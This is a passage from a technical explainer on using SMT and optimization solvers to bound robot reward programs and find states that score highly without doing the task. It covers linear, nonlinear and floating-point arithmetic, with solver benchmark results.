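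In the case without contact and with h above 0.3, Symba might start from d = 1 and h = 0.5, a state that scores 14 points and lies on no boundary. It then looks for a state that scores at least as well and lies on an additional boundary. It might find d = 0 and h = 0.6, with 17 points, and then d = 0 and h = 1, with 25. When no such step is left, Symba searches the whole formula for any state that scores above 25, which leads it to the contact case and a score of 26. There are only finitely many combinations of boundaries, so the search ends as long as Symba keeps alternating between the two types of query.

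Symba accepts only non-strict inequalities, such as h ≥ 0.3, so the lifting reward would need a small change. The formula would then also allow the 5-point bonus at exactly h = 0.3, so the intended state could score 12 instead of 7, but the overall maximum would stay the same.

The tool is mainly meant to maximize many terms over the same formula, reusing the states found for one term when it maximizes the next. Li and colleagues tested it on 1,065 program-analysis queries that averaged 56 objectives and 882 variables, and they stress the importance of this reuse. For a reward program, such a tool could supply the bounds that a branch-and-bound search needs. Maximizing the sum of the remaining lines as one objective takes into account tests that exclude each other, so the bound on the reward for a closed or an open gripper is correctly 10 instead of 20.

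Tsiskaridze, Barrett and Tinelli (2024), in *Generalized Optimization Modulo Theories*, put all these methods into a common framework. In their definition, the values of the objective need only a partial order, which means that some pairs of values may have no better member. A solution is optimal if no other solution is better. This covers several ways of combining objectives, and three of them are useful for finding flaws in a reward:

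- **Lexicographic.** The solver optimizes the first objective, and then the second among the solutions that are best for the first. Among the states that score above 7 without contact, we might first make the gripper's distance as large as possible and then the score. The answer is d = 2 and h = 1 with 23 points, a more obvious failure than the 25-point state, where the gripper is at distance zero.
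- **Pareto.** The solver looks for states in which neither objective can improve without making the other worse. With the same two objectives, every distance from 0 to 2 at h = 1 qualifies, since each extra metre costs exactly one point. Over the real numbers such a list can be infinite.
- **Boxed.** The solver optimizes each objective independently. Earlier work required all objectives to share the same constraints, and Tsiskaridze and colleagues removed this restriction. Their version matches the search for high-scoring failures with one query per violated clause of the intent predicate.

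The paper describes the search with three rules. One splits the remaining possibilities into parts, another replaces the best solution so far with a better one, and the third discards a part that has no solutions. Linear search never splits, while binary search splits at each midpoint. The paper proves that the search ends if the possible values of the objective contain no infinite chain of improvements. This is always true for a score in whole thousandths of a point within fixed limits, but usually false for real numbers. A second guarantee covers real numbers, provided that an optimum exists, no part of the search is unbounded, and a method such as simplex finds the best solution within each part. The paper contains no implementation or experiments.

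### When the maximum is infinite or out of reach

Both conditions of that guarantee can fail for a reward program. The optimizer's answer then looks strange, but it is usually informative.

Suppose we want the highest score without contact for heights below 0.3, written as `h < 0.3`. A height of 0.299 gives 5.98 points, and 0.2999 gives 5.998. The scores approach 6 but no state reaches it, so 6 is the least upper bound and there is no maximum. With `h <= 0.3`, the maximum would be exactly 6, at h = 0.3. Z3 marks an unattained bound by adding a term with `epsilon`, a symbol for an infinitely small amount.

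The maximum can depend on whether the variables are integers or real numbers. The first example in the νZ paper maximizes x + y subject to y < 5, x < 2 and y − x < 1. Over the integers, the maximum is 2, at x = y = 1. Over the real numbers, x can get arbitrarily close to 2 and y to 3, so the sum approaches 5 without reaching it.

An unattained bound, such as "no state scores 6 or more", is still valid, but it has no witness. One can get a state to run by querying a plain solver for a score above 5.99.

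An infinite answer means that the score can rise without limit. Symba detects this when it can increase the objective and no boundary stops the increase. Simplex detects it in much the same way, at an edge that has no second corner. For the lifting reward, it happens if someone forgets the upper limit on h or the lower limit on d. Without the limit on d, a distance of −1000 would score 1000 points. Most infinite answers come from a missing range like these, but it is worth checking that the simulator enforces the range before adding it. If a bug in the physics can launch the object arbitrarily high, the infinite answer is correct and an agent may find the same bug.

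Linear search without simplex gives neither of these answers. It keeps finding better states until someone stops it, so an optimizer that never finishes may be a sign that no maximum exists.

Everything so far applies to linear objectives, and Bjørner and colleagues describe νZ only as a tool for linear optimization. A reward that multiplies unknowns is nonlinear and calls for other methods. For such a reward, it is safest to treat Z3's value as a candidate and use an ordinary satisfiability query to check whether r can exceed it. If the query is unsat, the candidate is an upper bound, and running the program on the state Z3 returned with it shows whether the reward reaches that bound. If the query is sat, the solver has found a better state.

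### Maximizing machine numbers

A computer calculates with a finite set of machine numbers instead of the real numbers, which removes one of the two difficulties. Because the set is finite, it has a largest number below 0.3. In double precision, the best score for `h < 0.3` without contact is less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ below 6, and a state reaches it.

However, the solver can no longer use the simplex step, because rounding makes even a simple sum slightly nonlinear. Linear search may then step up through an enormous number of values. Trentin and Sebastiani avoid this in *Optimization Modulo the Theories of Signed Bit-Vectors and Floating-Point Numbers* (2019) by determining the bits of the best score one at a time, starting with the most significant.

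An 8-bit floating-point format illustrates the method. The first bit is the sign, the next three are the exponent e, and the last four are the fraction f. For e from 1 to 6, a positive number has the value 2^(e−3) × (1 + f/16). The number 6 is written 0.101.1000, since e = 5 and f = 8 give 4 × 1.5. An exponent of 111 means infinity if the fraction is zero, and NaN otherwise.

Suppose we maximize a score r in this format and the only constraint is that r is at most 6. For each bit, the solver checks whether the better of its two values is possible, given the bits already fixed:

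| Bit | Value tried | This requires r to be at least | Answer | Bits fixed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 0 | 0 | sat | 0 |
| exponent, first | 1 | 2 | sat | 0.1 |
| exponent, second | 1 | 8 | unsat | 0.10 |
| exponent, third | 1 | 4 | sat | 0.101 |
| fraction, first | 1 | 6 | sat | 0.101.1 |
| fraction, second | 1 | 7 | unsat | 0.101.10 |
| fraction, third | 1 | 6.5 | unsat | 0.101.100 |
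| fraction, fourth | 1 | 6.25 | unsat | 0.101.1000 |

The result is 0.101.1000, which is 6. Later bits could never make up for a wrong choice at an early bit, because each bit matters more than all the bits after it combined.

The hard part of designing the method was working out which value of each bit to prefer. For whole numbers, the solver can aim at a fixed target, the largest number the format can hold. For floating-point numbers, the target has to move during the search, and Trentin and Sebastiani call this moving target a dynamic attractor. In the example it starts at plus infinity, 0.111.0000, whose fraction bits are all 0. After the third answer rules out infinity, the largest number that fits the fixed bits is 0.101.1111, or 7.75, so the preferred fraction bits change from 0 to 1. Later failures lower the target to 6.75, then 6.25, and finally 6. If every allowed score is negative,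 as in a reward made up only of penalties, the best score is the one closest to zero, so the search reverses direction after the sign bit and prefers small exponents.

For a number with n bits, the method needs at most n + 2 solver calls, which is 34 for single precision and 66 for double precision. The two extra calls come at the start. One finds a first solution, and the other looks for a solution with an ordinary score if the first solution's score is NaN. The method often needs fewer calls, because it can skip a bit if the best state's score so far already has the preferred value at that bit. In the example, if the first solution were 6, only the four unsat calls would remain.

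### NaN and infinity as answers

NaN needs its own rule because every ordering comparison with it is false, so it is neither higher nor lower than any score. Trentin and Sebastiani allow it as the optimum only if every solution produces NaN. Otherwise, the solver ignores the NaN states and optimizes over the rest.

The rule is sensible for optimization, but it can hide a fault in a reward program. Suppose a PyTorch reward divides the height h by the gripper's distance d. At h = 0 and d = 0 it computes 0/0, which is NaN, and the maximization won't report it. Finding such states requires a separate query to check whether r can be NaN.

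Infinity is different because plus infinity is higher than every other score. If any allowed state makes the reward overflow to plus infinity, the solver can set the sign bit to 0 and all exponent bits to 1, and the maximum is plus infinity. The same PyTorch reward also returns infinity when it divides a positive height by a distance of zero. Training would actually receive this value, unlike an infinite answer over the reals, which no single state produces. After noting the overflow, one can add the constraint that r is finite to find the highest finite score.

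### How well it works

Trentin and Sebastiani tested their method in OptiMathSAT on 1,120 problems, which they made from a public collection of floating-point formulas. Most of the original formulas had only one solution, so they first removed or loosened some constraints. Then they picked a variable to minimize or maximize. Each problem had a limit of ten minutes. These are the results for the best setting of each method, with the total time for the problems it solved:

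| Method | Problems solved | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear search | 1,003 | 21.2 hours |
| Binary search | 1,016 | 19.0 hours |
| Bit by bit | 1,019 | 18.0 hours |
| Any solution, no optimization | 1,048 | 2.6 hours |

The bit-by-bit method solved the most problems, but only three more than the next best method. It is guaranteed to need at most 66 calls, which is useful when linear search performs badly. Some settings of linear search solved as few as 868 problems. On typical problems, the choice of method mattered much less than whether to optimize at all. Finding the best solution took about seven times as long in total as finding any solution. Even without an objective, 72 of the problems were too hard because each floating-point call is slow.

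No setting was best on every problem. Running all of them in parallel and taking the first answer would have solved 1,074 problems, 55 more than the best setting alone. All the methods found the same optimum whenever they finished, and a separate check with MathSAT5 confirmed the results. However, the problems came from a general collection, and the objective was always a single variable. A reward is typically a long sum that depends on most of the program, so these times are weak evidence of how long a particular reward program would take.

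For a linear reward, a faster way to get a bound that holds in floating-point arithmetic is to maximize over the real numbers, where simplex is available, and then check the result with a single floating-point query. For the lifting reward, the maximum over the reals is 26, and the solver returns unsat for r > 26 in double precision. This takes one slow call instead of up to 66. In other programs, rounding may raise the highest score slightly above the maximum over the reals, so the query should allow a small margin, such as r > 26.001.

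## Handling products, roots and exponentials over the reals

An optimizer can use simplex only if the score on each path is linear in the inputs, and few robot rewards meet that condition. Robot rewards often contain Euclidean distances, penalties on squared motor commands, or exponential or tanh terms that make the last few centimetres of an approach count more than the first. Solvers can still solve many of these nonlinear problems exactly, but they need other algorithms, and no algorithm can solve every problem that involves the sine function.

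### Writing the code as polynomials

Nonlinear real arithmetic allows addition, multiplication and comparison of real unknowns. Any other function has to become a condition on polynomials, usually with the help of a new variable:

| In the code | In the formula |
|---|---|
| `sqrt(x*x + y*y)` | new variable s, with s ≥ 0 and s² = x² + y² |
| `a / b` | new variable q, with q·b = a and b ≠ 0 |
| `0.1 * (a*a + b*b)` | the same expression |
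| `sin(t)` and `cos(t)` | new variables p and q, with p² + q² = 1 |
| `exp(-5*d)` | new variable u, with whatever polynomial facts about u we can supply |
| `1 - tanh(5*d)` | new variable v, with v·(1 + u) = 2u, where u stands for exp(−10d) |

If a distance √(x² + y²) is encoded as a variable s with s² = x² + y², the solver also needs the constraint s ≥ 0. Without it, the solver could set s to −2 for a gripper two metres away, since s² = 4 has the solutions 2 and −2, and a reward of −s would be 2 instead of −2. If the code only compares the distance with a constant, as in `dist < 0.05`, the root is unnecessary because x² + y² < 0.0025 is the same test.

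Division needs the guard d ≠ 0 because solvers let a division by zero take any value. Without the guard, if a reward adds h / d, the solver could set d to 0 and choose any value for the quotient. The guard also removes the states in which the real code divides by zero, so we need a separate query to check whether the code can reach them. Even with the guard, h / d has no upper limit as d approaches 0, so many authors add a small constant to the denominator. With h / (d + 0.01), the term is at most 100.

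The replacement for sine and cosine is exact if the angle appears nowhere else, because every point on the unit circle corresponds to some angle. If the code also reads the angle directly, the solver may pair an angle with the wrong sine. Any bound proved this way still holds, but the witness the solver returns may be a state that cannot occur.

### Decidable, at a price

Tarski published an algorithm in 1951 that decides every question about polynomials over the real numbers. In principle, a solver for this theory therefore never has to return "unknown", although it may run out of time. *More is Less* (2025) notes that the corresponding problem for integers is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

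Tarski's method was too slow to use. Collins proposed cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD) in 1975, and *Local Search for Solving Satisfiability of Polynomial Formulas* (2023) describes it as the first relatively practical method. CAD divides the space of inputs into finitely many cells so that no polynomial in the formula changes sign within a cell. All points in a cell then satisfy the same constraints, so testing one point from each cell is enough.

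For example, suppose a reward gives a bonus if the gripper is within 1 m of the object, and the code measures this with two horizontal offsets, x and y. The only polynomial is x² + y² − 1, which is zero on a circle. CAD first looks for the values of x at which the number of solutions for y changes, which are −1 and 1. These divide the x-axis into five pieces. Above each piece, it then divides the y-direction wherever it crosses the circle:

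| x | Cells in the y-direction |
|---|---|
| below −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 |
| between −1 and 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 |
| above 1 | 1 |

Thirteen points therefore settle any question about this bonus.

CAD is slow because of the step that removes a variable, as y was removed here to find −1 and 1. With several polynomials, this step also has to find where their curves cross, so it combines them in pairs and can roughly square their number. Starting with two polynomials in six variables, five such steps can produce 2³² polynomials, about 4.3 billion. This growth is doubly exponential in the number of variables, and it remains so in the worst case for later variants of CAD. Reducing the number of input variables, as with the distance and height in SAPIEN's lifting task, therefore matters much more here than in linear problems.

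### Ruling out regions instead of building every cell

Most of a cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD) is irrelevant to any one question. Two newer methods test a point first and, if it fails the constraints, use the algebra of CAD only to work out how much of the surrounding region also fails.

The coverings method appears in *Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints* (2020), and the solver cvc5 uses it. To see how it works, suppose the author of the lifting reward wants height to count for less when the gripper is far away, and replaces `20 * h` with `20 * h * (1 - d)`. On the path with contact and h above 0.3, the score is −d + 6 + 20h(1 − d). Can it exceed 26? The method chooses a value for d and checks whether any h is left:

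| d tried | What a score above 26 requires | Why it fails | Values of d ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | h > 2.05 | h is at most 1 | from 0 up to, but not including, 1 |
| 1 | 5 > 26 | false for every h | 1 |
| 1.5 | h < −2.15 | h is at least 0 | all above 1 |

In the top row, the requirement on h changes with d, but it stays at or above 1 for every d from 0 up to 1. One failed attempt therefore rules out the whole interval. After three attempts the intervals cover the full range of d, so the answer is unsat. With more variables, the method repeats this at each level, and a complete cover for one variable becomes a single excluded interval for the variable before it.

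Z3 uses NLSAT, a method by Jovanović and de Moura. According to *SC-Square* (2022), NLSAT also reuses the theory of CAD, but inside a different search. Coverings fit the usual two layers of an SMT solver, whereas NLSAT chooses the outcomes of the tests and the values of the inputs in a single search. For example, it might set d to 0.5 before deciding whether c is true. If no value of h then satisfies the constraints, NLSAT learns a clause that excludes a region around d = 0.5 whenever the conflicting constraints hold. The clause remains available when the search tries other branches.

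Both methods leave out polynomials that play no part in a conflict. They can still need doubly exponential time, but they often do well in practice. In the 2024 solver competition, SMT-COMP's *QF_NRA (Single Query Track)* (2024) gave these results on 3,104 polynomial problems:

| Solver | Solved within 20 minutes | Of these, unsat | Solved within 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3-alpha (based on Z3) | 2,813 | 1,395 | 2,430 |
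| cvc5 | 2,788 | 1,428 | 2,516 |
| Yices2 | 2,693 | 1,331 | 2,584 |
| SMT-RAT | 2,579 | 1,290 | 2,272 |

Each solver found between 86 and 96 percent of its answers within 24 seconds. If a query about a reward has run for a minute, starting a second solver is probably more useful than waiting. cvc5 is a good first choice for proving bounds because it gave the most unsat answers. SMT-COMP (2026) scheduled its latest results for July 2026, so the solvers' ranking may have changed.

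Finding a correct witness is a separate task from deciding whether a formula is satisfiable. In SMT-COMP's *qf nra model validation* (2025), solvers had to supply a solution for each of 2,777 problems. SMT-RAT gave 2,090 correct solutions and cvc5 gave 2,017, both without errors. Yices2 gave 2,105 correct solutions, but another 435 of its answers counted as errors. Running the original reward program on the witness catches such errors.

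A witness may also contain irrational numbers. If the gripper's offsets are both 1 m, its distance is √2 m, and a solver can store √2 exactly as the positive root of s² − 2. The original code needs a decimal number, so someone has to round the witness before running the code on it. Rounding can push an input across a threshold and change the score by several points.

### Replacing an exponential with a bounded variable

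Exponentials and sines are transcendental functions, so no polynomial formula describes them exactly. *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti, 2026) summarizes how adding them affects Tarski's result. Adding the sine makes the problem undecidable even with one unknown, while adding the exponential leaves it decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. There is no general way even to check a proposed solution, because a computer can calculate these functions only to a limited precision and a formula may hold only at the exact value.

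Bounds on a reward often need far less than the exact function. Let the lifting reward start with

```python
r = 2 * exp(-5 * d)
```

instead of `r = -d`. The gripper now earns 2 points at distance zero, about 0.74 at 20 cm and almost nothing at 1 m. We replace the exponential with a new variable u between 0 and 1, excluding 0. Without contact, the score on the best path is 2u + 20h + 5, which is linear again, and its maximum is 27. The original code returns 27 at d = 0 and h = 1, so the bound is exact.

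The replacement works well because d appears nowhere else. Suppose we learn from the simulator that an object above 0.3 m without contact is always at least 0.2 m from the gripper, and add this as a constraint. The true maximum without contact falls to 25 + 2·exp(−1), or about 25.74. But the solver still returns 27, with d = 0.2, h = 1 and u = 1, because nothing in the formula connects u with d. Running the code on d = 0.2 and h = 1 gives 25.74, which shows that the solver's answer is wrong.

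The remedy is to add a true statement about the exponential. Several will do:

| Fact added | Largest u at d = 0.2 | Bound on the score |
|---|---|---|
| none beyond u ≤ 1 | 1 | 27 |
| u·(1 + 5d) ≤ 1 | 0.5 | 26 |
| u·(1 + 5d + 12.5d²) ≤ 1 | 0.4 | 25.8 |
| if d ≥ 0.2, then u ≤ 0.368 | 0.368 | 25.736 |

The two middle rows follow from the series for exp(5d), whose terms are all non-negative when d is at least 0. They hold at every distance but contain products of unknowns. The bottom row is linear and almost closes the gap, but it helps only at distances of 0.2 m or more. Its constant must be rounded up from exp(−1) ≈ 0.36788, because 0.367 would exclude real states and produce a false bound of 25.734.

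The simplest bounds are enough for some questions. In ManiSkill's peg reward, each term of the form 1 − tanh(...) lies between 0 and 1, and the solver can prove that a failure scores at most 2.2 without any other facts about tanh.

### Letting the solver find the bounds

Incremental linearization automates this process, and both MathSAT and cvc5 use it. The solver replaces every nonlinear term with a new variable and solves the resulting linear formula. If that formula is unsat, so is the original, because the replacement can only add solutions. If it is sat, the solver checks the solution against the original nonlinear terms. If the values don't match, the solver adds a linear fact that excludes the solution and tries again.

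For the exponential, these facts come from straight lines. The graph of exp(−5d) bends upwards, so a line that joins two of its points lies above the graph between them, and a tangent lies below it everywhere. Suppose we ask whether the restricted reward without contact can exceed 26:

1. The solver returns d = 0.2, h = 1 and u = 1, with a score of 27. The true value of u is 0.368, so this state is impossible. The solver adds the line through the points at d = 0 and d = 2, which limits u to about 0.9 at d = 0.2.
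2. The solver returns d = 0.2, h = 1 and u = 0.9, with a score of 26.8. This is still impossible. The solver adds the line from d = 0.2 to d = 2, which limits u to 0.368 at its left end.
3. The formula is unsat, so no state scores above 26.

The solver handles products the same way, replacing h·d with a new variable z. In the reward with `20 * h * (1 - d)`, the score on the path with contact becomes −d + 6 + 20h − 20z. The solver might first return d = 0, h = 1 and z = −10, with a score of 226. Since d and h are never negative, it then adds z ≥ 0, which is enough to prove the bound of 26. The coverings method needed three samples and some algebra to prove the same bound. However, linear solvers return only rational numbers, so they cannot find a solution that requires a distance of exactly √2.

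A similar method can handle rewards rewritten in whole numbers, for example for KLEE. *Incomplete SMT Techniques for Solving Non-Linear Formulas over the Integers* (2020) makes products linear by splitting one factor into cases. If a reward multiplies the height h by the number of fingers in contact, which ranges from 0 to 3, the product is 0, h, 2h or 3h. Dančo, Chvalovský and Janota (2026), in *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic*, improve the linear facts used for powers and mixed products, which earlier versions handled poorly. They report that their tool, built on Z3's linear solver, competes with the best solvers overall and clearly beats them on problems dominated by such terms.

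Approximating a curve closely with straight lines takes many steps, so Gallego-Hernández and colleagues extended Yices2 with curved bounds, much like those in the middle rows of the table for u. They bound the exponential from below with polynomials and from above with fractions of two polynomials, since no polynomial stays above it everywhere. On 2,512 problems with exponentials and sines, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, the tool proved 954 unsat, 44 more than MathSAT, which uses straight lines. The difference was much larger for limits under ten seconds, which suggests that linear facts need more rounds but remain easier to handle in large numbers.

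### What δ-sat promises

Solvers can also give a slightly less exact answer. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) defines a procedure that takes a formula and a small positive number δ. It returns either *unsat*, which means that the formula has no solution, or *δ-sat*, which means that the formula has a solution if each constraint may be violated by up to δ. For example, r > 26 is weakened to r > 26 − δ. The paper proves that such procedures exist for a wide range of functions, including the exponential and the sine, as long as every variable has a limited range.

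dReal is a solver of this type. It starts with a box that contains the ranges of all inputs and computes limits on each expression over the whole box. With d from 0.2 to 2 and h from 0.3 to 1, the restricted reward lies between about 11 and 25.736. A query for more than 26 is therefore unsat immediately. For a query above 25, the box remains possible, so dReal splits it. In the half with h up to 0.65, the score is at most 18.74, so dReal discards that half and continues with the other. It stops when no box is left, or when it finds one so small that its points satisfy the constraints to within δ. This method works with any function whose limits over an interval a computer can calculate, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

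An unsat answer from dReal proves that the formula has no solution, but dReal may also answer δ-sat when the original formula has none. Suppose we ask for a score above 25.736 with δ = 0.001. The true maximum is 25.73576, so no state qualifies, but dReal may return δ-sat because the maximum exceeds 25.735, the threshold lowered by δ. An error this small hardly matters for a reward.

Thresholds cause much larger errors. Under the original lifting reward, the highest score for any state with h at most 0.3 is 7. If we ask dReal whether any such state scores above 10, it may still return δ-sat, because it weakens the test for the 5-point bonus to h > 0.3 − δ. At h = 0.3, the solver can then add the bonus and reach 12. A smaller δ doesn't help, because h = 0.3 passes the weakened test for every positive δ. Asking only about heights up to 0.299 does help if δ is well below 0.001, but then the proof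 doesn't cover the last millimetre up to 0.3.

False alarms of this type are common. In experiments by Gallego-Hernández and colleagues, dReal returned δ-sat for 558 problems with δ = 0.001, but their own tool proved at least 226 of these (about 40%) unsat. Lowering δ to one billionth barely changed dReal's results. Their tool can also return δ-sat, but it weakens only constraints that contain an exponential or a sine. It keeps a height threshold exact, so it could not return the false 12-point state.

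Even with this tool, about half of the 2,512 problems remained unsolved at the time limit. A δ-sat result also isn't evidence that a state scoring above the bound exists, so one has to run the original reward code on the returned point. The point is a witness if its score is above the bound; otherwise the question remains open.

### Maximizing a nonlinear score

Simplex looks for a maximum at the corners of the feasible region, but a nonlinear objective may reach its maximum elsewhere. Suppose the reward designer subtracts 20h² from the original lifting reward to discourage lifting too far. Without contact and with h above 0.3, the best score at each height is 5 + 20h − 20h². This score approaches 9.2 as h falls to 0.3 and is 5 at h = 1, but it peaks at 10 when h = 0.5. This is why *Pushing the envelope of Optimization Modulo Theories with Linear-Arithmetic Cost Functions* (2014) restricts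 the objective to linear arithmetic.

For a polynomial score, we can work around this with ordinary bound queries. NLSAT can prove that no state on that path scores above 10, and running the program at h = 0.5 gives a score of 10. If we don't know which value to test, we can use binary search. For the restricted exponential reward, the scores at h = 1 start just above 25, and the crude bound is 27. Eight queries narrow the maximum to between 25.734 and 25.743, if the solver can decide each one.

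In 2021, Bigarella and colleagues built the search into an optimizing solver by combining OMT with incremental linearization. The solver maximizes the linear approximation, checks the resulting state against the real functions, and adds facts if the state is impossible. Because the approximation includes every real state, its maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum. In our example, the bounds fall from 27 to 26.8 and then to 25.736. Running the code at d = 0.2 and h = 1 gives 25.7357, which is within 0.001 of the bound reached after two added facts.

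This gap can never close, because the maximum is 25 + 2/e, which is not the root of any polynomial with integer coefficients. A solver that works with rational numbers or exact roots of such polynomials cannot return it. The user has to choose an acceptable gap, and for rewards a thousandth of a point is usually more than enough.

*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) expresses maximization as a single logical statement that some allowed state scores at least as high as every other allowed state. Its solver combines box splitting, numerical optimization and a search for counterexamples. The solver proposes a state and looks for one that scores higher. If it finds one, it uses that state to rule out the proposal and others like it, then tries again. The method can handle exponentials in the objective, but its answers are correct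 only up to δ, so thresholds need the same care as in dReal.

The general framework of Tsiskaridze and colleagues also allows nonlinear objectives, but for a reward with many exponentials, finding the best state within each part of the search is still the hard part.

### The computer doesn't use real numbers

All these answers hold for exact arithmetic, but the reward program runs on rounded machine numbers. The difference is usually tiny, but it sometimes changes the result of a test. Suppose a PyTorch reward divides h by the distance √(x² + y²) after checking only that x isn't zero. Over the reals, the distance is then always positive, so a solver can prove that the code never divides by zero.

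In double precision, x can be 10⁻²⁰⁰ while y is 0. The square of x would be 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is too small for the format to represent, so the computer rounds it to 0. The distance then also becomes 0, and the reward is infinite for any positive height. Floating-point solvers can still use a solution over the reals to find a candidate quickly, but they have to check it with the program's own rounding.

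## Solving with exact floating-point arithmetic

An SMT solver's floating-point theory treats each unknown as a floating-point number and rounds the result of every operation, as the processor does. It follows IEEE 754, the standard behind the `float` and `double` types of most programming languages, so it includes infinities, NaN and separate positive and negative zeros. A bound proved in this theory holds for the running program if the compiled code performs the same operations in the same precision. But such a proof can take hundreds of times longer than one over the real numbers, and much of the research on floating-point solving is about avoiding this slowdown.

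Exactness matters most at thresholds. Suppose the lifting reward computes the height as `h = base + lift`, where base is 0.1 and lift is at most 0.2. Over the real numbers, h never exceeds 0.3, so no state earns the 5-point bonus and the highest score is 7. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, which passes the test `h > 0.3`. The state with a lift of 0.2 therefore scores about 12, a result that a solver for real numbers would rule out.

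In Z3's Python interface, `FPs("d h", Float64())` declares d and h as doubles instead of reals. The constants inside each `If` then need the same type, but the rest of the query can stay the same.

### From numbers to bits

Solvers usually handle the theory of floating-point arithmetic by bit-blasting. They represent each number by its bits, turn each operation into a Boolean circuit, and give the resulting formula to a SAT solver. A double becomes 64 Boolean variables: 1 for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the fraction. The formula consists of small clauses. For example, if a circuit computes a bit z as "x and y", the formula gets the three clauses "x or not z", "y or not z" and "z or not x or not y".

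Even an addition needs a fairly large circuit. In the 8-bit format from the section on optimizing solvers, which has four fraction bits, adding 0.375 to 6 takes three steps:

1. Give both numbers the same exponent. In binary, 6 is 1.1000 × 2² and 0.375 is 1.1000 × 2⁻², so the second number shifts four places to the right and becomes 0.00011 × 2².
2. Add them. The sum is 1.10011 × 2², or 6.375.
3. Round to four fraction bits. The sum lies halfway between 6.25 and 6.5, and the default rule picks the neighbour whose last bit is 0, which is 6.5.

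The circuit has to work for every pair of inputs, so it must contain every possible shift and every case of the rounding rule, plus the rules for infinities and NaN.

Multiplication needs a larger circuit than addition, because a multiplier adds up one shifted copy of the first number for each bit of the second. In 2024, Yang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Symbolic Execution of Floating-point Programs* that multiplying two 64-bit integers takes 20,417 Boolean variables and 68,929 clauses. They add that floating-point operations produce even more complicated formulas because of IEEE 754's extra requirements. Multiplying by a constant takes a much smaller circuit. The number 20 is 10100 in binary, so the term 20h in the lifting reward needs only two shifted copies of h. Squaring a distance or a motor command multiplies unknowns by unknowns, so it needs the full circuit.

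Solving with exact floating-point arithmetic can be slow even on very small problems. Yang and colleagues report that Z3 took 38 seconds to solve x³ = 27 for a 64-bit floating-point x, and 0.15 seconds for a real x. For the floating-point version, the SAT solver has to work backwards through two multipliers to find x.

A solution found over the reals may stop being a solution when it is rounded to a floating-point number. Yang and colleagues give the example of the test `c - 1.0 == 1.1` in 32-bit arithmetic. Over the reals, c = 2.1 passes. But 32-bit numbers just above 2 are twice as far apart as those between 1 and 2, and no 32-bit c makes `c - 1.0` equal the one closest to 1.1. If a reward program gave 100 points for passing this test, a solver working over the reals would report a bonus that no agent could collect.

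### KLEE and floating-point inputs

The original KLEE had no suitable solver for floating-point formulas. *Floating-Point Symbolic Execution* (Liew, Schemmel and colleagues, 2017) explains that the original KLEE replaces symbolic floating-point expressions with concrete values, so each path covers only one set of floating-point numbers. For the lifting reward, KLEE might fix both d and h at 0. It would still explore both values of the contact flag, but both height tests would fail every time, so the highest score it found would be 1.

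Teams at Imperial College London and RWTH Aachen University independently added floating-point support to KLEE, but it didn't quickly become part of the standard tool. Yang and colleagues used KLEE 2.3 for their 2024 study and still had to add the support themselves. Any later version is worth checking first with a two-line test that marks one double as symbolic and branches on whether it exceeds 0.3. If KLEE reports only one path, it has replaced the symbolic value with a constant.

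After the two teams learned of each other's work, each wrote 43 test programs (28 synthetic and 15 based on existing software) without seeing the other's tool. They then exchanged programs, improved their tools separately for about a month, and compared the tools on all 86 programs. Each tool ran 20 times on every program, with one hour per run to explore paths and another to generate test inputs.

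| | Aachen | Imperial |
|---|---|---|
| Expected bugs found, of 49 | 33 | 33 |
| Correct programs explored completely, of 52 | 35 | 38 |
| Programs that timed out, of 86 | 21 (24%) | 24 (28%) |
| Programs that crashed the tool, of 86 | 9 | 2 |

Neither tool reported a false bug, and 32 of the 33 bugs they found were the same. So both tools found about two thirds of the bugs, and both missed the same 15.

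These results are probably optimistic for reward programs, because the teams chose programs that their tools could handle. Imperial's team made inputs symbolic one at a time and stopped just before its tool could no longer make reasonable progress. In each group of programs, the median amount of symbolic input was 8 or 16 bytes, enough for one or two doubles. The lifting reward needs 16 bytes for d and h, and a reward that reads a dozen joint angles needs 96. Solvers have improved since 2017, though, and newer ones such as Bitwuzla are much faster than Z3 on this theory.

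Most of the difference in speed between the tools came from how they wrote their formulas. KLEE stores every input as an array of bytes, and Z3 was slow on formulas that mixed arrays with floating-point numbers. Imperial's tool replaced the arrays with bit-vector variables where it could. After the main comparison, the teams found that KLEE was calling Z3 through an interface that bypassed Z3's specialized strategies. With a better interface, Z3 could bit-blast Imperial's formulas directly, and Imperial's tool ranked higher on 51 programs and Aachen's on only one. Writing the reward directly in Z3 avoids these arrays.

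The teams also had to decide how long a single query may take. With a short fixed limit, KLEE gives up on paths even when plenty of time is left, while a long limit lets a query run past the end of the hour. Imperial's team therefore added a dynamic solver timeout. During exploration, each query may use all the remaining time. During test generation, KLEE divides the available hour equally among the tests, so 60 tests get one minute each. This keeps KLEE on schedule, but a single hard query can still use up the rest of the exploration time. In a search for high rewards, dividing the time equally between the paths would be safer.

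Even these specialists forgot about special values. Two programs they had labelled correct were wrong because adding infinities produced NaN. A third computed √(x²) and failed for tiny x, because x² loses most of its digits when it is too close to zero.

### Five ways to solve a path condition

Yang and colleagues built five solving methods into the same version of KLEE, which makes their study the fairest comparison of these methods on real code. The methods differ in how they look for an input that satisfies a path condition:

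| Method | How it works | Can it prove unsat? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | Bit-blasts the formula, using Z3, Bitwuzla or MathSAT5 | yes |
| Real-number solver | Solves over the reals with dReal or cvc5, rounds the solution, then searches nearby machine numbers | no |
| Fuzzing | Turns the formula into a program that crashes when the formula is true, and fuzzes it with JFS | no |
| Integer simulation | Replaces each floating-point operation with a function that uses only integers, which KLEE then explores | yes |
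| Distance minimization | Turns the formula into a distance from a solution and minimizes it with goSAT | no |

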